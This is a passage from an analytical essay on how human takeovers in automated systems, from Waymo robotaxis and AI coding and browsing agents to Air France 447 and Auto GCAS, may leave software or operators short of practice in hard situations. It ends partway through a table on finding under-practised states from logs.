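If all 829 cars were in the blackout at once and each sent a request every two minutes, the assistants would receive about 415 requests a minute, nearly three times what they can handle. The table compares this case with an ordinary day and with a blackout in which the cars need less help.

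| Invented situation | Requests per minute | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: 3,000 cars, one request each per 30 minutes | 100 | 50 |
| Blackout: 829 cars, one request each per 2 minutes | 415 | 208 |
| Blackout with fewer requests: 829 cars, one each per 10 minutes | 83 | 42 |

The 30-second answer time and the request rates are made up, and several of the assumptions are unrealistic. The 829 cars were not necessarily all in the area at once. The calculation also assumes that all 70 assistants could answer questions from San Francisco, although some would have been busy with other cities or might not have had the right certification.

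The queue would eventually stop growing, because a car waiting at a junction doesn't reach the next one. Suppose each car drives for two minutes after getting an answer before it needs another. With 829 cars sharing 140 answers a minute, each car gets one about every 5.9 minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving and 3.9 waiting. At any moment, about 550 of the 829 cars would be standing still.

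On the ordinary day in the table, 70 assistants would be plenty. If cars run into difficulty independently of one another, the number of requests would usually stay between about 80 and 120 a minute. But a power cut creates the same difficulty for hundreds of cars at once. A company that staffs for the average number of requests will be short of people when the cars are in the hardest conditions.

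A company could keep three times as many assistants on duty, but most of them would have little to do on ordinary days. It is probably cheaper to make the cars less dependent on confirmation, as Waymo's blackout marking should. A company can also take cars off the road. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer taxis available, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. Taking cars off the road works best before they start to queue, since a car already stuck at a junction may need help to leave.

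### Wrong advice about a school bus

In the Austin school bus case, help was available, but a remote assistant mistakenly answered "No" to a Waymo car's query, and the car then drove past the bus.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the assistant answered, and another followed the Waymo past it. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan.

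Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The Waymo staff with foreign licences work overseas, and a delay of a fraction of a second should hardly matter when a bus keeps its stop arms out.

The office is more convincing when it questions the companies' assurance that their cars will reject dangerous advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for it to reject an answer that its software requested because it was uncertain. In Austin, the car apparently followed the assistant's answer, so its initial caution did not protect against the assistant's mistake.

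Waymo's trouble with school buses came partly from its software, not only from bad advice. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, records a recall by Waymo for a software defect. Cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus would sometimes set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars in November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The Austin case was one of the later incidents. NHTSA is investigating whether the update was adequate.

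### Closed freeway lanes and police officers

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 were different because the cars kept driving when they should have stopped or changed course. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure.

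Waymo recalled its cars in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the behaviour that led to the recall may have occurred because the software failed to recognise a construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a recall notice in reporting that Waymo cars entered closed lanes at least eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, and Wilkins writes that three cars entered a coned-off closure a few days later. However, Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates a three-car incident on Route 101 to 5 November. If both accounts describe the same incident, it is evidence that the update failed only if it happened after the update.

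Another incident involved a *traffic break*, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold back the vehicles behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Waymo car that tried to drive past the police. Hogan did not know what a traffic break was when first encountering one, but still slowed down and stayed behind the officers.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

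On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall. The other concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the software update for the second recall on 6 November.

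### Did earlier human help cause these failures?

None of this evidence shows that the software failed because people had handled difficult situations for it in the past. Test drivers may have habitually taken over near roadworks, leaving the software with little experience of closed lanes. But the recall reports attribute the failures to recognition and priorities, and they don't trace either to a lack of practice. Temporary closures and police gestures also vary a great deal, so software might handle them poorly even if nobody had ever taken over.

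The power cut is the case most clearly connected to human help, because some cars waited for confirmation that came late. But Waymo had designed them to wait. The delays show that the cars relied on people at the time, but not whether years of confirmations had made the software any worse at judging junctions where the traffic lights were out.

On the freeways, remote assistance could help only if the software detected a problem. When a car mistakes a closed lane for an open one, nothing prompts a request for help. More assistants would have shortened the queues in San Francisco, but they would probably have done little for a car already driving past the cones as if the lane were open.

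Testing the idea would require records of how often people handled each situation and how well the software later performed there without help. Outsiders cannot do this because the companies refuse to publish even an overall rate of assistance.

These failures should be weighed against a strong overall safety record. Waymo told Markey that over its cars' first 127 million driverless miles, they had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The failures barely affect that figure because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the incidents in closed freeway lanes, and there was no crash in the Austin school bus case.

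The closed-lane incidents were rare, too. Waymo's fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in February 2026. If it drove at least as much in the autumn, the 11 incidents that Wilkins counts over about six weeks come to roughly one per 2 million miles. But most of those miles had no closed freeway lanes. To judge the cars' competence at closures, we would need to know how many they encountered and how many they handled correctly.

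Crash statistics for driverless cars include the effect of help from remote assistants, so they don't show how safe the cars would be alone. They also leave out much of the harm a car causes when it stops and waits, such as blocking a junction or delaying an ambulance.

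## Does the same gap appear in AI agents that work on computers?

Language-model agents also hand awkward steps to people. These are programs in which a language model chooses actions such as clicking a button, editing a file or running a command. Suppose someone asks an agent to renew a parking permit on a council website. The agent finds the right page, but the user signs in, picks a date from a menu the agent can't operate, and approves the payment. The user does the hard parts, like the delivery operator at icy kerbs. But the agent may have practised those steps elsewhere, because its developers can train it on copies of websites and software with no user present.

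### Where people take over

Companies require some of these handovers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, its browser agent pauses at login pages, asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse, and asks the user to take over when it gets stuck. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says users may have to finalise transactions, accept terms of service and create accounts themselves. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the agent from buying anything, creating accounts or permanently deleting files, even with the user's permission.

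| Agent | Signing in | Paying |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's cloud browser | The user fills in a secure form | The agent asks for confirmation first |
| Gemini in Chrome | A password manager can do it, with the user's permission | The agent may ask the user to take over |
| Claude in Chrome | The agent needs permission to enter sensitive information | The agent may not do it |

These rules are mostly about risk, so a takeover at a payment page isn't evidence that the agent would have mishandled the payment. Google warns that its agent may ask the user to take over a step the agent can normally do itself.

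When OpenAI launched its cloud browser, a task stopped if the site required a login or a payment. The agent missed much more than practice at logging in, because it never reached the account pages behind the login. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the new sign-in form to 25 August 2026. Now the user signs in and the agent continues from there.

Other takeovers happen because the agent is struggling. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each did 20 web tasks with an agent. People stepped in to correct wrong clicks, break loops, and deal with drop-down menus and captchas (tests meant to keep automated programs out). Some stopped the agent before it could make a mistake, particularly in tasks they had already had to repeat because of its errors, and a habit of taking over could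 start this way.

One group of users stepped in rarely and late, but then tended to finish the task themselves. With these users, the agent doesn't carry out the hard step or any of the steps after it.

It is unclear how much of the work people did in this study. The human share is 35% based on the paper's totals (1,476 human steps and 2,748 agent steps), but about 16% based on its averages per task.

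Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would step in, and built an agent that asks for help at those moments. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier version, even though both used the same underlying browsing agent. Such a system might keep asking for help with steps the agent had since learned to do, which could make a habit of takeover permanent.

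### What the companies record

A takeover could teach the agent something if the company recorded it and used it for training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, says the software took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. OpenAI could train on the screenshots taken while the agent was in control, depending on the user's settings. Taking none during a takeover protects passwords, but it also leaves out what the user did. In the parking example, the screenshots would show the agent reaching the difficult menu and then continuing with the date already chosen, but not how the user chose it.

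OpenAI says the model in its current cloud browser cannot see the username and password that users enter in the secure form. Other information from websites falls under the user's data settings. OpenAI doesn't say on its help page whether the software records the screen when a user takes over a stuck task.

Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* describes an agent that may ask the user to take control of a remote browser to enter passwords or payment details. The agent works only if the Keep Activity setting is on, and that setting also lets Google use people's activity to improve its AI. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists screen captures and page content from the remote browser among the data Google collects. The notice's section on the remote browser mentions no exception for times when the user is in control.

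Business customers usually have stronger protection. OpenAI does not train on their content by default. Anthropic's *What Personal Data May Be Processed by Computer Use?* gives a similar rule for the company's commercial products and says the company normally deletes screenshots within 30 days. Where these rules apply, neither the user's actions nor the agent's become training data, so who was in control does not affect the model's training.

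None of these documents establishes that a company trains its agents on what users do during takeovers.

### How often people step in

Most of the figures on human intervention come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. However, experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

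Few of these interruptions were takeovers. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In 7%, the user wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code, and in another 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. Interruptions for these last two reasons occurred in roughly one turn in 100. This figure probably underestimates how often users take over, because the published reasons cover only 68% of interruptions and people can also edit the code after the agent has stopped.

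Approvals are much more common than takeovers, but they deprive the agent of less experience. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate in discussing Claude Code's permissions. When a user approves an action, the agent carries out its own choice and sees the result. As with Waymo's requests for confirmation, it misses only the experience of deciding alone whether to go ahead.

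Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. In Claude Code, though, users interrupted more often as tasks got harder, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

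*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work in 45.7%. An objection usually gives the agent another attempt, so it can add to the agent's experience of difficult states. In 25% of sessions, people wrote all the code they saved to the project and used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining existing code or debugging.

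About 59% of the code that agents wrote survived into the saved version. People deleted about 30%, agents rewrote about 8%, and people rewrote the remaining 3% or so by hand. People may also have written replacements for some of the code they deleted.

Chat logs alone can miss these repairs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions, including some from an earlier release of SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. Only 9.33% of the episodes, or about 1,500, had a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those required an explicit correction from the developer. Some of the unresolved episodes may have ended with the developer giving up on the agent and fixing the bug in another window, where the log would not record it.

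### Learning when to request help

An agent that knows when it needs help could let people step in less often. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, tested this without involving people, using simulated household tasks such as finding an object that someone may have moved. A small language model chose the actions from text descriptions. At each step, a separate *helper* model decided whether to call in a stronger model for that step.

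To train the helper, the researchers first ran the tasks with help arriving at random, at rates from 0% to 100% of steps. The records therefore showed what tended to happen both with and without help, which habitual takeover prevents. The researchers then set a price r for each call, with success worth 1, and calculated where help was worth its price:

request help if (extra chance of success) > r × (extra calls expected)

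The extra calls include later ones, since help now may change how many requests follow. Finally, they trained the helper to copy these decisions.

On the harder type of task, the small model succeeded 30% of the time alone and 67.5% with help at every step, which took 7.8 calls per task. With the trained helper and a medium penalty for using help, it reached 62.5% with about one call per task. Requesting help at random about as often gave 47.5%. A simpler rule, which requested help whenever the estimated chance of success fell too low, gave 42.5%. Under this rule, the small model would get control back after a call and soon run into difficulty again. There were only 40 test tasks, so a difference of 5 percentage points is two tasks.

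The researchers also tested how the helper coped with states missing from its training data. They divided the training tasks into familiar ones, where the calculated best decisions led only through recorded states, and unfamiliar ones, where those decisions led to a state that nobody had recorded. They then compared two ways of training the helper, with these results at the medium price:

| Helper trained on | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Calls per unfamiliar task |
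|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded states | 63% | 49% | 0.78 |
| Only states along the best path | 60% | 29% | 3.35 |

Training on a wider range of states made the helper much better on unfamiliar tasks, and it made fewer calls. Both helpers faced the same tasks, so task difficulty doesn't explain the difference between 49% and 29%. But the more successful helper had trained on other states from those tasks, while the other hadn't trained on them at all, so part of the advantage may come from knowing the tasks.

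When the price per call for help was high, success fell to 47.5%, and about three quarters of the failures involved the small model choosing actions that didn't exist. Min and colleagues say this happened because frequent help took the model into states it hadn't trained on, but this setting had the fewest calls, at 0.4 per task. Perhaps the small model did badly because it had to continue alone for longer after each call, but the study didn't test that.

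These tests can't show whether repeated help makes an agent weaker, because the small model did not learn from the help it received.

### Why a user's takeover may not remove the practice

A robot that learns on the job loses a chance to practise whenever its operator takes over, but language-model agents do much of their learning before anyone uses them. Tang and colleagues describe training that rewards a model when its code passes automated tests, which doesn't require a human. Baumann and colleagues compared their data with eight public datasets of coding agents' runs, none of which included prompts from real users. If a developer later fixes a bug by hand, the agent can still practise on similar bugs in training.

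The same could work for the parking permit. Engineers could build an imitation council website, give the agent a fake bank card and let it make thousands of payments. The model may also have read instructions for dealing with a rejected card. And people can record how they do such tasks. *WebChain* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents 31,725 recordings of people doing tasks on real websites, with 318,000 steps in total.

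This protection has limits. Fan and colleagues point out that artificially generated data often miss complex, valuable tasks. An imitation website may lack the unusual error message that made the user take over. Companies might also train an agent to stop at every payment page, which would give it little practice at the steps that follow, even in simulation. And if developers came to rely more on records of real use, users' takeovers would affect training more.

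*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers deliberately disrupted tasks on websites. The strongest agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 44.5% of the disrupted tasks. The disruptions affected people much less, mostly by making them take more actions and more time. Like the robots that failed in the middle of botched attempts, these agents did worse when something had gone wrong, but the tests provide no evidence that this is related to users taking over.

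### Does habitual takeover make these agents worse?

No study described here shows that habitual takeover makes a computer-using or coding agent perform worse, and there seems to be no other published study that does. Some evidence points the other way. Between August and December 2025, the number of human interventions per Claude Code session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on its users' hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic was also improving the product during that time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the interventions.

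The experiment with two robots proposed earlier would be easier to run with coding agents. Two copies of an agent would learn from a developer's repair of a bug. One would also try to fix that bug on its own from a saved copy of the project, while the other practised on ordinary code. The researchers would then give both copies new bugs to fix without help. They should also test the original agent, since its earlier training might already have made it good at such bugs.

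If one copy fixed 50% of the bugs and the other 44%, the researchers would need about 1,100 test bugs per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running that many tests would be slow with robot arms but feasible with software. Live websites are harder to study this way, because nobody outside the council can reset its payment system to the moment before the user took over.

OpenAI could get weaker evidence from its August policy change by measuring how well its agent worked on account pages when users first started signing in, and again after any training on signed-in sessions. If performance improved much more on account pages than on public pages, lack of experience would be a plausible reason for the earlier weakness.

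## Can people be relied on to keep handling the hard cases?

A company could decide to leave the hard cases to people permanently. The delivery operator already drives down icy kerbs well, and the robot would risk some bad falls while learning to do it. Icy kerbs are a small part of the work, so paying an operator to handle them may cost less than training the software and proving that it works. If the operator will always be there, making the robot good on ice might even be a waste of effort. Such partnerships can also perform well. In experiments by Ankile and colleagues, robots and operators together completed 98% of supervised runs, and Waymo's cars have a strong safety record with remote staff on call.

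### Designing the model around the person

Research on *learning to defer* makes this argument precise. The method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains a classifier, which answers a question, together with a rejector, which decides whether to use the classifier's answer or a human expert's. One application is content moderation, where software filters out the obvious cases and people check the rest.

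The aim is for the team to make as few mistakes as possible. Let r(x) be 1 if case x goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it, and let c be the cost of asking. Training then tries to minimise the average of:

(1 − r(x)) × (1 if the model is wrong, otherwise 0) + r(x) × (c + 1 if the person is wrong, otherwise c)

The best rule sends a case to the person whenever the person's chance of error plus c is lower than the model's chance of error. The model's mistakes on those cases don't count, so training gives it no reason to be good at them. A small model can then use its limited capacity on the cases it keeps. (A model big enough to do everything well wouldn't have to make this sacrifice.)

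A small change to a neural network usually leaves the number of mistakes the same, so that number can't guide training. The 2020 paper therefore replaces it with a smooth substitute and proves that minimising the substitute also leads to the best team, given enough data. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends the approach to a choice between several experts.

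Suppose the delivery robot's computer has room for one of two models. The all-rounder fails at 3% of dry kerbs and 20% of icy ones, while the specialist fails at 1% of dry kerbs and 60% of icy ones. Both ask for help at every icy kerb, where the operator fails 2% of the time. A failure costs 1 point on a dry kerb and 10 on an icy one. These are the expected costs for 900 dry kerbs and 100 icy ones:

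| Invented situation | All-rounder | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| The operator always answers | 47 | 29 |
| The operator misses 10% of icy kerbs, and the robot goes ahead | 65 | 87 |
| The operator misses 10% of icy kerbs, and the robot stops | 55 | 37 |
| The operator never answers, and the robot goes ahead | 227 | 609 |

With a reliable operator, the specialist is the better choice even though it is terrible on ice. But if the robot goes ahead whenever nobody answers, the specialist loses its advantage once the operator misses more than 4.5% of icy kerbs.

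A safe stop changes this. The third row assumes that the robot loses 1 point each time it waits at the kerb, in which case the specialist wins however often the operator is away. This result depends on the penalty being small. At 6 points, which is plausible if the robot is blocking a road, the specialist would do about as well by continuing onto the ice.

This is a strong argument for leaving the robot incompetent on purpose, but it depends on knowing how well the person does in each kind of situation. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) describes how to use as few examples as possible to find out where an expert makes mistakes. Sometimes dividing the work doesn't help. On two chest X-ray tasks in *Who Should Predict?* (2023), no method produced a team that beat the human alone, and the paper's own method left the decisions to the human.

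The objective above also treats the person's error rate as fixed and leaves out their response time. These simplifications are reasonable when the person is studying an X-ray, but less so when they suddenly have to control a moving car.

### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total, almost all of them in driving simulators. The studies timed how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or hazard appeared. The average across 520 results was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres. The results ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had little reason to hurry.

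Comparisons within the same study show what makes a difference:

| Condition | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Taking over for the second time, not the first | 1.00 seconds faster |
| A warning with sound, not just a visual one | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having had eyes closed | 1.19 seconds slower |

The results for sound and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies. Drivers were quicker at their second takeover, which suggests that even a little practice helps, but they may also have been quicker because they now expected a request. In a few other studies, drivers responded about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request.

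Drivers seem to take over faster in real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, gives an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. One likely reason is that people who test self-driving cars watch the road, while in nearly three quarters of the results that Zhang and colleagues collected, the driver was busy with something else.

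These averages don't show the slow responses, which matter most for safety. Suppose takeover times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 18 drivers in 1,000 would then need more than 7 seconds, and about 3 would need more than 10. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

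Earlier warnings would help some of these drivers, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that people may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Drivers can also respond quickly but badly. The review counts a takeover as complete when the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way, and a driver can do either without understanding what is happening.

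A car can stop if the driver doesn't respond, but stopping on a fast road is more dangerous than a delivery robot waiting at a kerb. In *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated cars that prompt the driver to take over near roadworks and brake steadily to a halt if the driver doesn't. At their example braking rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h would need about 9 seconds and 130 metres to stop. They warn that such stops can easily create conflicts with other traffic. They cite earlier research that estimated the chance of an emergency stop at 7.7% to 16.2%, but this estimate depends on assumptions about how drivers react and isn't based on counts of real stops.

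### How automation takes away practice

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails.

The operator then gets less practice. Bainbridge notes that physical skills fade without use, especially the fine judgement of how strongly to act and when. A former expert may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth around its target. It is then hard to tell whether the machine is faulty or the operator misjudged the last correction. People usually take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

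People who take over also need to know what has been going on. Operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency takeover allows no such preparation. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, so operators can't stay informed by watching closely all day. The machine may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault gets out of control.

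Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which later generations of operators would not have. The paper suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in.

The paper is an argument based on other people's research, and it doesn't measure how fast skills fade. More recent warnings have the same limitation. In November 2026, a US safety committee for general aviation, which covers most private flying, said that declining hand-flying skills can contribute to crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. About 40 of these accidents happen in a typical year, and roughly half are fatal (Walsh, 2026, *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*). The committee recommends regular hand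 flying, but its warning doesn't include a test of pilots' skills.

The committee also studied 41 such crashes. In 11 of them, all fatal, pilots flying by sight had continued into conditions that required flying by instruments. Six of those pilots held instrument ratings, which show that a pilot once had the skill but not that the pilot had used it recently.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

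The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and then the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the normal protection against a *stall*, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

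The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to handle this. The speed shown on one display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Several fault messages appeared, but none clearly indicated that the speed readings disagreed. A loud altitude alert sounded for 34 of the next 46 seconds.

The aircraft had been stable until then, and the airspeed problem lasted only about a minute. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the system discarded its measurements of the wing's angle when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the co-pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The captain returned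 about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later.

The co-pilots had 6,547 and 2,936 hours of flying experience. Both had practised dealing with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous training season, but the simulation did not include the burst of fault messages. Neither had trained for this procedure or for flying by hand at high altitude. The co-pilot who was flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. On long flights, the autopilot normally flies the plane between take-off and landing.

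Other crews had struggled in similar situations. The BEA's study of earlier airspeed failures in cruise suggests that crews never used the emergency manoeuvre, and that almost all those who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant. An internal Air France report had also found that some long-haul or newly trained pilots had poor flying skills.

The BEA also blamed other factors, including confusing displays, the shock of the disconnection and poor division of work between the co-pilots. More practice might not have saved the flight, and we can't tell from one crash how often such handovers fail. Still, the BEA recommended regular practice in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude, and simulator exercises that surprise pilots.

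In May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Air France and Airbus guilty of corporate manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). The aviation magazine Airways reports that the court cited known risks, including ice in the probes and inadequate pilot training. Airbus is appealing to France's highest court (Airbus, 2026).

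### When neither side has had practice

In the Air France crash, the autopilot couldn't handle the situation and handed control to pilots who had barely practised handling it. Safety calculations can easily miss this double weakness. They need to use the rate at which people fail in the same situations where the machine fails. If a machine fails once in 1,000 trips and people fail half the time in those situations, both will fail once in 2,000 trips. Using an overall human failure rate of once in 50 attempts would give a rate of once in 50,000 trips, which is 25 times too low.

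Operators who drive the delivery robot down icy kerbs don't have this problem, because they take over often enough to get plenty of practice. Bainbridge makes the same point about plants with frequent alarms. In the earlier example, operators drove the robot down 190 icy kerbs in 10,000 trips, which would be 19 each if ten operators shared the work equally.

The tilt, with one wheel over the edge, came up only 10 times in those 10,000 trips. At that rate, each operator would face it about once and the robot would handle it by itself about once in 20,000 trips, so neither would be well prepared for it.

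Improving the robot can make this worse. If it learns to handle ordinary icy kerbs, the operators will stop driving it down them and lose their skill on ice. They will then get only the rare cases that the robot still can't handle. A new operator might have to rescue a tilted robot without ever having driven one on ice.

### Machines that act when people can't

In some systems, the machine takes over from the human. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when a fighter pilot is about to fly into the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory explains that the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map to predict a collision, and starts a recovery at the last instant. *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One, explains that the pilot can override the system but doesn't have to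 do anything, so it works even if the pilot is unconscious.

Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and says it can prevent 98% of these deaths. The count of rescues comes from an organisation that helped develop the system, and it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

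Fighter pilots almost always avoid the ground by themselves, so ordinary flights would rarely test the automatic recovery system. Its developers therefore deliberately tested it in situations that pilots usually handle themselves. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights, about 16 per flight, without a failure. If the tests were independent and representative, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.2%.

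Auto GCAS shows that a machine can be the last safeguard in a hard situation, but its task is unusually well defined. It has to pull the aircraft up before it hits mapped terrain. It also needs reliable data, which the Air France autopilot lacked when it disconnected because of conflicting speed readings. A similar system would be much harder to build for a driverless car that has to interpret a police officer's gestures.

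### When human backup is sound

Leaving a hard state to people permanently is sound if five conditions hold:

- The system or the overseer recognises the state early enough. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes without doing so.
- Slow responders can still act in time, even when many systems need help at once.
- The people have practised in that state recently, either in real service or in a realistic simulator.
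- Tests show that they do better in that state than the system would.
- The system can do something safe if nobody answers.

The icy kerb case can meet all five conditions because the robot can recognise ice or stop when it's unsure, operators practise all winter, and waiting a few minutes on the pavement does little harm. The tilt case fails the practice condition unless the company trains its operators for it. A driver watching a film at 70 mph may not have enough time to take over, and stopping in a fast lane is a poor alternative.

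These conditions also have to keep holding as experienced operators leave and the machine takes over more of the work. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly during every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that isn't practical. Keeping people as permanent backup therefore means paying for their practice as well as the time they spend on difficult cases. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends that training for extreme situations teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

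Bainbridge advises automating shutdown when it is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't shut down in flight, but well-practised emergency actions may give the crew time to think. When a failure develops within seconds, people are too slow, and the system needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the system.

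## How can such gaps be found before the overseer leaves?

A company that plans to supervise its robots less can look for experience gaps while its operators are still there to prevent accidents. It can use its records to decide what to test.

### Recording who was in control

The company should first split each run's record into stretches where the robot was in control, where a human was in control, and where the robot resumed control after a takeover. Besides the proposed and executed actions, Gao and colleagues want the log to include each takeover's trigger, outcome and purpose. The purpose matters because a takeover to back away from danger provides different information from one to finish the task. The log should also include the software version, since ten attempts by last year's software are weak evidence about this year's.

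Failed attempts belong in the log even if they are useless for training. *Recova* (2026) describes a recovery system for robot arms that leaves failed stretches out of the training demonstrations but keeps them in a session log, which also records which controller was acting. An automatic outcome check could log a delivery robot's descent as successful even though the robot broke the eggs it was carrying. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that even a simple check of whether a robot has grasped an object can miss what its sensors don't detect.

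### Finding the states with too little practice

The company next groups similar states and counts the visits, the takeovers and the outcomes when nobody took over. For each group, it then estimates how often the robot would get there alone and divides that by the number of unaided attempts in that group. The table shows this calculation for a version of the earlier kerb example in which a robot that fails on ice ends up tilted, and the operator rescues every tilted robot.

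| Group of states | Visits | Takeovers | Unaided attempts | Unaided failures | Expected visits with nobody there | Expected visits per unaided attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
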